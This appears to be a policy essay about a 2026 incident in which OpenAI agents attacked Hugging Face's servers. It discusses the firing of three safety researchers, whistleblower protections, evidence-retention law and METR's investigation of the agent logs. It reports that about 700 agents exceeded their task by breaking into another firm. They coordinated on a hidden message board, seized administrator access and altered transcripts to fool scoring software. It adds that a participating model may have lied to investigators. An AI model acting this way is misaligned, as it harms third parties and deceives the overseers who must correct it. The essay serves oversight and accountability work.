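The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In the summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Such designs would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI's investigators later used to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs.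 Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs for its investigation of the attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

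On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

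OpenAI said in a statement of 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, adds OpenAI's claim that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

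The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against Wang unclear.

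All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote in the letter that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

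The two sides agree on several points. OpenAI allowed some contact with METR and Greenblatt, and Korbak used Signal for part of it. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's leaders also said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep models' reasoning visible and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. The two sides mainly dispute whether confidential information left the company, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three if they had been less outspoken.

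The evidence does not settle either question. The differing explanations and simultaneous meetings make a pretext plausible, and Wiblin thinks they made the justifications seem "probably pretextual". But The Information's article gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to investigate, and the researchers had publicly criticised the company for some time without losing their jobs. Disappearing messages may have removed evidence that would have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI, which makes the dispute harder to resolve. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence against former staff. OpenAI could still give each researcher a specific written explanation in private, and the researchers say it has not.

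None of the three appears to have sued. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter cannot compel an answer, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one.

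### Does the law protect talking to outside safety groups?

If the three sued under SB 53, their contact with Greenblatt and METR would probably not count as whistleblowing, because neither is a public authority or an OpenAI employee. California's general whistleblower law would not help either, because it protects reports to government bodies and people inside the company.

They would have a better case based on what they told OpenAI. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and an executive, and Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. As members of safety teams, both were probably covered employees. They would still have to show that they reported a specific and substantial danger, and a proposal about future model designs may be too general. If a court accepted that a protected report contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove its independent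 reasons by clear and convincing evidence. It could hardly do that without identifying the information it says they mishandled.

The federal bill would also leave most contact with outside groups unprotected, but it would cover reports to "another individual working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. An embedded evaluator, or a METR researcher whom the company had brought in to examine an incident, might fit that description. Korbak could then argue that the bill protected what he told METR as part of its investigation, though probably not a private conversation on another subject.

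European law is the most generous to whistleblowers. The directive protects people who disclose a breach publicly if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public is imminent. Its preamble mentions civil society organisations among the possible recipients. An employee in Paris might therefore be able to go to a safety group if the AI Office ignored a report. But the directive would not cover an informal exchange of research ideas that revealed no breach.

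No American law clearly gives AI staff a protected way to report to an independent organisation with technical expertise, which the 2024 letter called for. This gap matters because METR's researchers can probably interpret an agent transcript faster than most prosecutors. State officials could narrow the gap by hiring such experts, or legislators could approve particular organisations to receive reports on the state's behalf.

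### What company policies promise

Companies could protect such conversations without waiting for legislators. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy after the dispute over its exit agreements. Its Preparedness Framework tells employees to use that policy if they think the company has broken the framework. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

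In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised them protection from retaliation and let them take complaints about the officer to the board. Anthropic also committed not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns. xAI's risk policy says only that employees are protected if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which is close to what the law already requires.

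OpenAI had the most transparent policy in that assessment and now faces the most serious public accusation of retaliation. The facts are in dispute, so the accusation does not prove that the policy failed. But the institute could grade only what companies had published, and a good written policy is weak evidence of how managers treat the people who use it. Better evidence would be the number of reports each year, how long the company took to answer them, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

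The dismissed researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this for METR's embedded staff by telling employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a warning.

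### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to control what staff share. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Some OpenAI employees had complained for years that security was too lax and that foreign governments could easily obtain the company's technology. Tolerating unapproved channels for technical discussions would make such theft harder to detect.

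Secrecy can also serve safety. If a new design makes models more capable but harder to monitor, an employee who publishes the details to stop one company from using it might help competitors build the same thing. Pachocki warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and the dismissed researchers feared much the same outcome.

However, these arguments support limiting who receives the information and how, more than banning outside contact in general. A report to the attorney general need not reveal anything to competitors. An outside evaluator can work on the company's own computers, which lets the company check what information leaves. Balesni said he removed company secrets before sending his proposal to Greenblatt, which is a reasonable compromise if he did it properly.

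Model architecture is the hardest case because the design itself may be the hazard. Anthropic's rule would stop an employee from telling METR's embedded staff about a new design that hides a model's reasoning, even if that design were the main reason for concern. A company could let a few named evaluators see such designs under strict security, and tell employees in writing that they may discuss the designs with those evaluators.

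## Which records must be kept, and for how long

California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to keep very few of the records needed to investigate a dangerous experiment. None of the three states expressly requires a company to keep agent transcripts, model weights or internal messages. The main protection for most of these records is an older, more general rule that a company expecting a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant evidence, even if its normal schedule calls for deletion.

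### What the AI laws require

Under California's SB 53, a developer may black out parts of the safety documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The act's only retention period covers those passages, requiring the developer to "retain the unredacted information for five years" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act doesn't say when the five years begin, but the date of publication seems the natural start. If so, OpenAI would have to keep until 28 May 2031 anything it blacked out of the framework it published on 28 May 2026.

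This duty covers only what a company wrote for publication and then removed, so a company that publishes a vague framework has little to redact and little to keep. The act also does not list failure to retain information among the violations that carry a civil penalty. It does list failure to comply with the company's own framework, so a company that promised in its framework to keep its test records could be fined for destroying them.

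New York's legislators originally wanted much more. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, had two retention rules. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to keep a full copy of its safety protocol, with the dates of any changes. It also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to keep both sets of records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. State officials could ask to see the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. A company that broke any of these rules faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

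Neither rule survived the negotiated amendment, which repealed and replaced the original article. Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The only retention rule in the amended text from the New York State Senate is California's five-year rule for blacked-out passages. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and, as in California, they do not expressly cover a failure to retain information. A new state office may consider requiring more information after serious incidents, which could lead companies to keep more records, but the text does not mention retention there.

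California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to keep safety protocols and test records until five years after a model stopped being available. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter predecessor of SB 53.

The "deployment plus five years" period reappeared in Illinois for a different document, the full report of each annual audit. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must keep this report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It is unclear which model this means. If any frontier model counts, a company that always has one on the market can never destroy an audit report.

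Illinois auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including the full versions of published documents, but the company may restrict their note-taking and forbid them to copy or keep anything. The company's own files may therefore be the only complete record of what the auditors saw. State officials may ask for the audit report, but the company can black out parts of their copy too.

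Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European code of practice must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, and incident reports for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that one measure in the safety chapter also covers the extra technical documentation that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office can request that documentation.

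| Rule | What the company must keep | How long, and from when | Who may ask to see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Passages blacked out of published safety documents | Five years, presumably from publication | The act names nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | The act names nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus the full audit report | Five years for blacked-out passages; deployment plus five years for audit reports, with audits starting in 2028 | The auditor sees full documents; the state's emergency agency and attorney general may request the redacted report |
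| EU code, safety chapter | Detailed safety records and incident reports | At least ten years for safety records, apparently from the model's release; at least five for incident reports | The AI Office, at least for technical documentation |

### Programmes that end before a release

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, lets its staff use it for three months and then ends the programme because the model keeps trying to escape. Under California's SB 53, the company never has to publish a transparency report on the model, because that duty applies only when a model is deployed to outsiders. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the law does not require it to keep the assessment itself, or the transcripts and test results behind it.

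New York's original bill would probably have required the company to keep its test records for five years after staff stopped using the model. The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for purposes such as training or evaluating it, so three months of use by staff would probably have counted. If the company had only trained and tested the model, even the original bill would probably not have applied.

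The European code has a similar weakness if its ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, because the period would never start for a model abandoned before release. The separate retention period for incident reports may still apply to signatories, but a programme can close without a reportable incident.

This gap is strange because legislators in all three states accepted that an unreleased model could be dangerous but tied most of the paperwork to release. Records of abandoned programmes may also be especially useful to other researchers, since a company that stops work over a dangerous result has learned something it would not have learned from a successful launch.

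Under a US federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.62, doctors who run drug trials must keep case histories with all the observations and other data relevant to each participant. If the FDA approves the drug, they must keep these records for two years after approval. If the sponsor never applies for approval, they must keep them until two years after the trial is discontinued and the FDA has been notified. Quietly abandoning a trial therefore does not start the two-year period. FDA officials may inspect and copy the records in the meantime.

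An AI version of this rule could require a company to keep transcripts, test results and decision memos until two years after it had closed a programme and told a regulator. That is shorter than the European ten years, but the period would at least begin when the work ended. The main practical difficulty is that AI companies currently have no duty to tell an American regulator when they close a research programme, so legislators would have to create that duty as well.

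Companies can object that records are also a liability. Thieves can steal them, opponents in court can demand them, and staff who know that every message will survive may write less. The last objection is the most serious, since an engineer who avoids putting a doubt in writing leaves no warning. But it applies mainly to casual messages. Software produces agent transcripts and test results automatically, so a rule requiring companies to keep those would do little to discourage frank discussion.

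### When a legal hold begins

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a lawsuit or investigation. In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects litigation, which can be long before anyone sues. In 2003, Judge Shira Scheindlin explained in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case in New York, that once this duty begins, a company must suspend its routine deletion and issue a hold.

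The company's lawyers usually start by working out which employees and systems have relevant material. They tell those employees to keep it and ask engineers to switch off automatic deletion. They may also have to contact suppliers that hold records for the company, such as a firm that provides test environments. The lawyers have to check that automatic deletion has stopped, because software can keep deleting records even after employees have been told to keep them.

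A legal hold covers only what is relevant to the expected dispute. If an AI agent broke into another business's systems, that would include the transcripts, security logs, test design and messages about whether to stop the run, and probably the model's weights.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how late the duty to preserve evidence can arise. Until OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, the damage it knew of seemed confined to its own systems, so it had little reason to expect a lawsuit. It was therefore probably under little legal pressure to keep anything before then. Its responders preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July anyway, which was good incident practice and may have saved evidence that OpenAI was not yet legally required to keep.

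The gap is worst for near misses. If an agent escapes its test but staff catch it before it reaches anyone outside the company, there may be no victim and so no reason to expect a lawsuit. The company can then delete the records on schedule, even though they might have helped it or others prevent another escape.

### Penalties for destroying evidence

In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do when electronic evidence disappears. The judge first asks whether the party had a duty to preserve the information, failed to take reasonable steps and lost something that it cannot restore or replace from elsewhere. If so, the available remedies depend on prejudice and intent:

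- If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. These can include letting the jury hear evidence about the loss.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell jurors that they may, or must, presume it was unfavourable. The judge can even decide the whole case against the party.

Even gross carelessness is not enough to justify the severe penalties, so a company that forgot to switch off automatic deletion is in a much better position than one that knowingly left it on. State courts apply their own rules.

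Destroying records can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The investigation need not have begun, because the statute covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. Prosecutors must prove intent, so an engineer who lets a routine deletion run without thinking about an investigation has not committed this offence, but an executive who speeds up the deletion after hearing that an agency is asking questions may have committed it. The statute covers matters before federal departments and agencies and bankruptcy cases, and separate law covers obstruction of congressional inquiries.

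### Google's vanishing chats

Epic Games sued Google over its app store in August 2020. Google had a duty to preserve evidence, but its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed a setting to keep them. Google left that choice to each employee, including those under a legal hold.

In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to deprive its opponents of them. He ordered Google to pay some of the plaintiffs' legal fees. At the trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Nobody can tell how much the missing chats influenced the jurors, who had plenty of other evidence.

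Judge Amit Mehta was more lenient about similar behaviour in the US government's case over Google's search business. He criticised the company's failure to keep chats but declined to punish it, because a penalty would not have changed his decision on whether Google had broken the law. A company that uses disappearing messages may therefore escape punishment, but it cannot know beforehand how strict its judge will be.

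Disappearing messages are a particular problem in AI research because key decisions during an incident are often made in chat. A rule that relies on engineers to turn off automatic deletion while they are trying to contain an agent will probably fail, as a similar rule did at Google. Companies would do better to hold incident discussions in a channel where automatic deletion is always off. This would also avoid arguments about motive like the one over the Signal messages in OpenAI's 2026 dismissals.

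### ChatGPT logs and the promise to delete

A hold can also preserve too much. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. It wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to show that the product reproduced its work. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days after users deleted them. The newspaper feared this would destroy evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

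On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that were supposed to be deleted automatically. It did not affect ChatGPT's business and university versions, or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had no part in the case, but a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

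The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new logs, which stopped on 26 September 2025 except for certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The privacy dispute continued when Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

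OpenAI had a strong argument that the order was too broad. For more than four months, the company had to keep the private conversations of a very large number of people because a small share of those conversations might contain copied articles. The newspaper also had a point, because nobody can take a fair sample once logs have been deleted. If the two sides had agreed earlier to keep a random sample, they might have protected the evidence with much less intrusion on users' privacy.

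European privacy law makes it harder to preserve records that contain personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and companies may not keep it for longer than they need it. The regulation makes exceptions for legal claims and legal duties, but the duties must come from EU or member-state law. An American court order does not automatically qualify as such a duty, so a company that preserves records broadly to comply with one may have to show that it needs them for a legal claim.

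Research transcripts usually contain fewer customer secrets than ChatGPT logs, but transcripts from the 2026 break-ins may include the victims' data and code. Victims could reasonably want that material deleted, while investigators need to know what the agent took. One compromise is to seal a complete copy that very few people can access, and let staff work from a version with the stolen data removed.

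### The deleted book datasets

The remaining dispute concerns records deleted before any lawsuit. OpenAI had trained earlier models on two collections of books, apparently taken from the pirate library LibGen. It deleted the collections in 2022, before it released ChatGPT and before authors began suing it in 2023. The authors wanted to know why. If OpenAI deleted the files because it knew it had acted illegally, this could support a finding of wilful infringement, for which American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work.

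OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. It later argued that its reasons were protected from disclosure because they involved legal advice. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI could not rely on an innocent explanation while keeping the evidence about it secret, and ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal.

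The order shows why a company should record its reasons when it deletes something sensitive. A short note written at the time by the research team, stating the storage policy that applied, would be better evidence than an explanation that lawyers assemble three years later. If the company discussed the deletion only with lawyers, it may have to choose between keeping their advice private and defending the deletion. The order does not establish that OpenAI broke a duty to preserve the files, which would require proof that it expected a lawsuit in 2022.

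### From day 0 to day 90

Suppose a Californian company ends a research programme on day 0 because its agent escaped from a test and broke into another firm's server. The other firm has not noticed. Staff had used the model internally for months, but the company never released it. On day 30, routine deletion removes the programme's transcripts, weights, test results and memos. The company's chat system also deletes every message after 30 days. A federal investigator asks for the records on day 90.

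| Rule, taken on its own | What survives for the investigator |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53, or the RAISE Act as amended | Passages blacked out of published safety documents; a state office may hold a summary of internal risks |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | The same, plus an audit report if an auditor happened to cover the programme |
| The RAISE Act as first passed | The safety protocol and detailed test results, because staff had used the model |
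| EU code, for a signatory | Probably nothing under the ten-year rule; perhaps incident reports |
| A rule copied from drug trials | Transcripts and test results, until at least day 730 |
| A legal hold issued on day 0 | All relevant records that existed that day, including the weights and chats back to day −30 |

The board's minutes will probably survive in every case because companies normally keep them permanently, but they may not show what the agent did.

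In this example the company should have issued the hold on day 0, because it knew that its agent had broken into somebody else's server. If it forgot, a court in a later lawsuit could order measures to repair the damage to the victim's case. If executives let the deletion run so that the victim could not use the records, the court might tell the jury to presume that the records would have hurt the company's case. The executives might also face prosecution if they had a federal investigation in mind.

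If staff had instead caught the agent inside the company's own network, nobody outside would have a claim, and the company might have no reason to expect an investigation. The deletion on day 30 would then probably be lawful, and by day 90 there would be almost nothing left for a hold to preserve.

Timing matters even more for chats. If a company deletes them after 30 days, a hold placed on the day a programme closes saves the previous 30 days of messages, while a hold placed 20 days later saves only the last 10 days before the closure. If a researcher first raised the alarm six weeks before the closure, her message is lost either way. At OpenAI, roughly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the discovery of the attack. A company with 30-day chat deletion should therefore start preserving records at the first serious alarm, without waiting for its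 lawyers to foresee a lawsuit or its executives to close the programme.

The cost of storage is rarely a good reason to refuse a hold on records. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which costs tens of dollars a month to store. Keeping the weights secure costs much more, and some files may be too hazardous to store in the ordinary way. A hold ensures that the records exist while the two sides argue about access, but it does not entitle the investigator to see them.

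### Who should approve a deletion

Most deletion needs no approval. If a committee had to approve the deletion of every temporary file, either work would stall or the committee would approve every request without checking it. The harder cases are the records of a halted or terminated programme, and of any run in which an agent crossed a security boundary.

The programme's manager is a poor choice as sole approver for deleting its records, because they may show that the manager ignored a warning. The same is true of the chief executive if the warning went that high. The general counsel knows which lawsuits the company expects and should always be asked, but also has the job of defending the company. A lawyer will also judge the deletion by whether the law allows it, and the law will often allow deleting the transcripts of a near miss even if the safety team still needs them.

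It seems better to require three people to agree before a company deletes records: a lawyer who confirms that no hold applies, a safety researcher who confirms that the records have no further use, and somebody outside management's control, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board. Any of them could block the deletion, for much the same reason that one person should be able to order a pause. A company that keeps a file too long can still delete it, but it cannot recover a file that it deleted too soon.

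A veto over deletion could lead the company to keep everything for ever, which would harm privacy and security. Each veto should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps a year, unless the person who used it gives a new reason. The company could delete personal data earlier if nobody needs it for the investigation. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could settle disagreements if it had staff to read the files.

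When the company deletes records, it should keep a permanent entry listing what it destroyed, when, under which rule and with whose approval. The entry would take up almost no space and need not contain anything dangerous. An investigator who arrived on day 90 would not have the transcripts, but would know that they had existed and whom to question about them.

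## Agent logs as evidence for outside investigators

An outsider may not be able to work out what happened in a dangerous experiment even if the company keeps every record of it. The records can be incomplete or wrong, and the company usually decides which ones an outsider may see. OpenAI let three outside researchers study its records of the Hugging Face attack, and this is probably the best public test so far of agent logs as evidence.

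### What an investigator needs

The agent transcript is the natural place to start because it includes the agent's reasoning, which in this case changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before outsiders had read the transcripts, said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a correct answer but believed the software would reject it because of how they had obtained it. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents took, but not this motive.

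An agent's own transcript is weak evidence of what happened on other computers, so an investigator also needs network and system logs that somebody else collected. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's transcripts both show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

Investigators can match one log with another only if both have reliable times. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate when those actions happened, and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

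Investigators also need to know which version of the model ran and with which safeguards, and should ideally be able to run it again. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Sol ran without some of its usual safeguards, so its name alone would mislead an investigator about which safeguards were in place.

The agents' instructions told them to use one specified software flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. But the agents also sent one another requests through the message board and may have treated these as instructions, so an investigator needs everything an agent read during its run. The investigator also needs the test's actual scoring code, because the agents had studied a public version of the test and expected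 a check that OpenAI's version did not contain.

Evidence of staff decisions comes mostly from messages, incident files and interviews. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's technical report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. OpenAI did quote its agents in the accompanying post. The complaint about employees is more serious, because agent transcripts cannot show why responders let the test continue on 27 June.

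### Copying the evidence before cleaning up

When OpenAI rebuilt its damaged package server in early July, it erased the agents' first message board as a side effect. Responders had already preserved the old server's storage, which is presumably how OpenAI later dated the first message to 17:06 UTC on 12 May.

The agents built another board on 8 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. That day its responders also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, according to OpenAI's technical report. They had to stop the agents, but every such step changes the evidence that an investigator will later examine. Cutting the network connection first usually does less damage, because it contains the agents without altering what is on the disks. Staff can then copy the disks before they delete accounts or rebuild anything.

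By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board, so they could have edited messages before OpenAI copied them. METR thought this unlikely because it saw agents try to change or delete messages but never succeed. However, it had no transcripts from that day, so it could not rule out edits.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

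Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but says virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as the origins of the behaviour in training and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

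OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the researchers to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. In return, the researchers could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the text did not disclose, and they stated that it had not.

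### How the researchers checked for missing records

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It gave the researchers about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they needed a way to find out what the selection left out.

The researchers used the message board to check whether their set of transcripts was complete. Every message must have come from some agent, so a complete set should contain any message picked at random. In an early sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

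OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the board, which left less room for bias. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the probable agent behind six more, but could not trace the last one. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though some transcripts had gaps. One untraced message in 100 would also be compatible with the transcripts missing the agents behind about 5% of the activity, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim.

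The researchers discovered only on their third visit that some transcripts contained altered records of what agents had done. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The alterations they saw were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the scoring software, and only rarely people. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because more careful alterations would have been harder to find.

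OpenAI's account seems to conflict with this. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if those systems receive a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave to METR. Neither organisation has explained the difference, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a person and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. They could not determine from this evidence what OpenAI's managers knew, why the model had learned to behave this way, or whether the planned repairs would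 work.

### Were the terms acceptable?

Critics object most strongly to the August report's scope. The report left out the weeks when OpenAI's staff missed or misjudged the warnings, and the days after 13 July when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR itself had proposed in July that outsiders should examine how such behaviour arose in training and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. It also accepted, according to The Decoder, that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. That is a good reason to publish a narrow report in August, but not to stop there. No outside investigator appears to have published an account of the staff's decisions since.

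The researchers also could not run the main model, although METR had asked for this in its proposal. OpenAI replied that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but OpenAI kept the weights, so it could still let an investigator test the model on isolated computers.

Another weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The transcripts were often millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, too much for three people to read in six days. The researchers checked samples by hand and found mistakes. In one case, Sol described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR could not exclude the possibility that Sol had lied to it. More time, or a second analysis by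 an unrelated company's model, would have made the conclusions more reliable.

Critics of OpenAI's control over publication also worry that a company that dislikes a report can refuse to invite the same investigators again, even if it deletes nothing from the report. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from admitting investigators, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

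Accepting such terms seems to have been the better choice, though some critics think the researchers should have refused. Without the investigation, the public would have only OpenAI's statement about tampering. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the work, calls OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent". But the researchers got most of their data because OpenAI chose to invite them back, and a company with more to hide could have ended the work after the first two days.

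### Logs that reveal later changes

Engineers can make it much harder for anyone to rewrite a log unnoticed. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string called a hash. Changing the data even slightly gives a different hash. In a tamper-evident log, each hash depends on the new record and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end.

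In a toy hash chain, each record has a two-digit code. The code is joined to the previous hash, and the new hash is the remainder when the resulting number is divided by 97. The chain starts with h_0 = 50. Suppose somebody later changes the second record from "agent contacts an outside server" (code 45) to "agent reads a local file" (code 46).

| Record | Original log | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
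| 1. Agent starts the test (12) | 5012 gives 65 | 5012 gives 65 |
| 2. Agent contacts an outside server (45), changed to agent reads a local file (46) | 6545 gives 46 | 6546 gives 47 |
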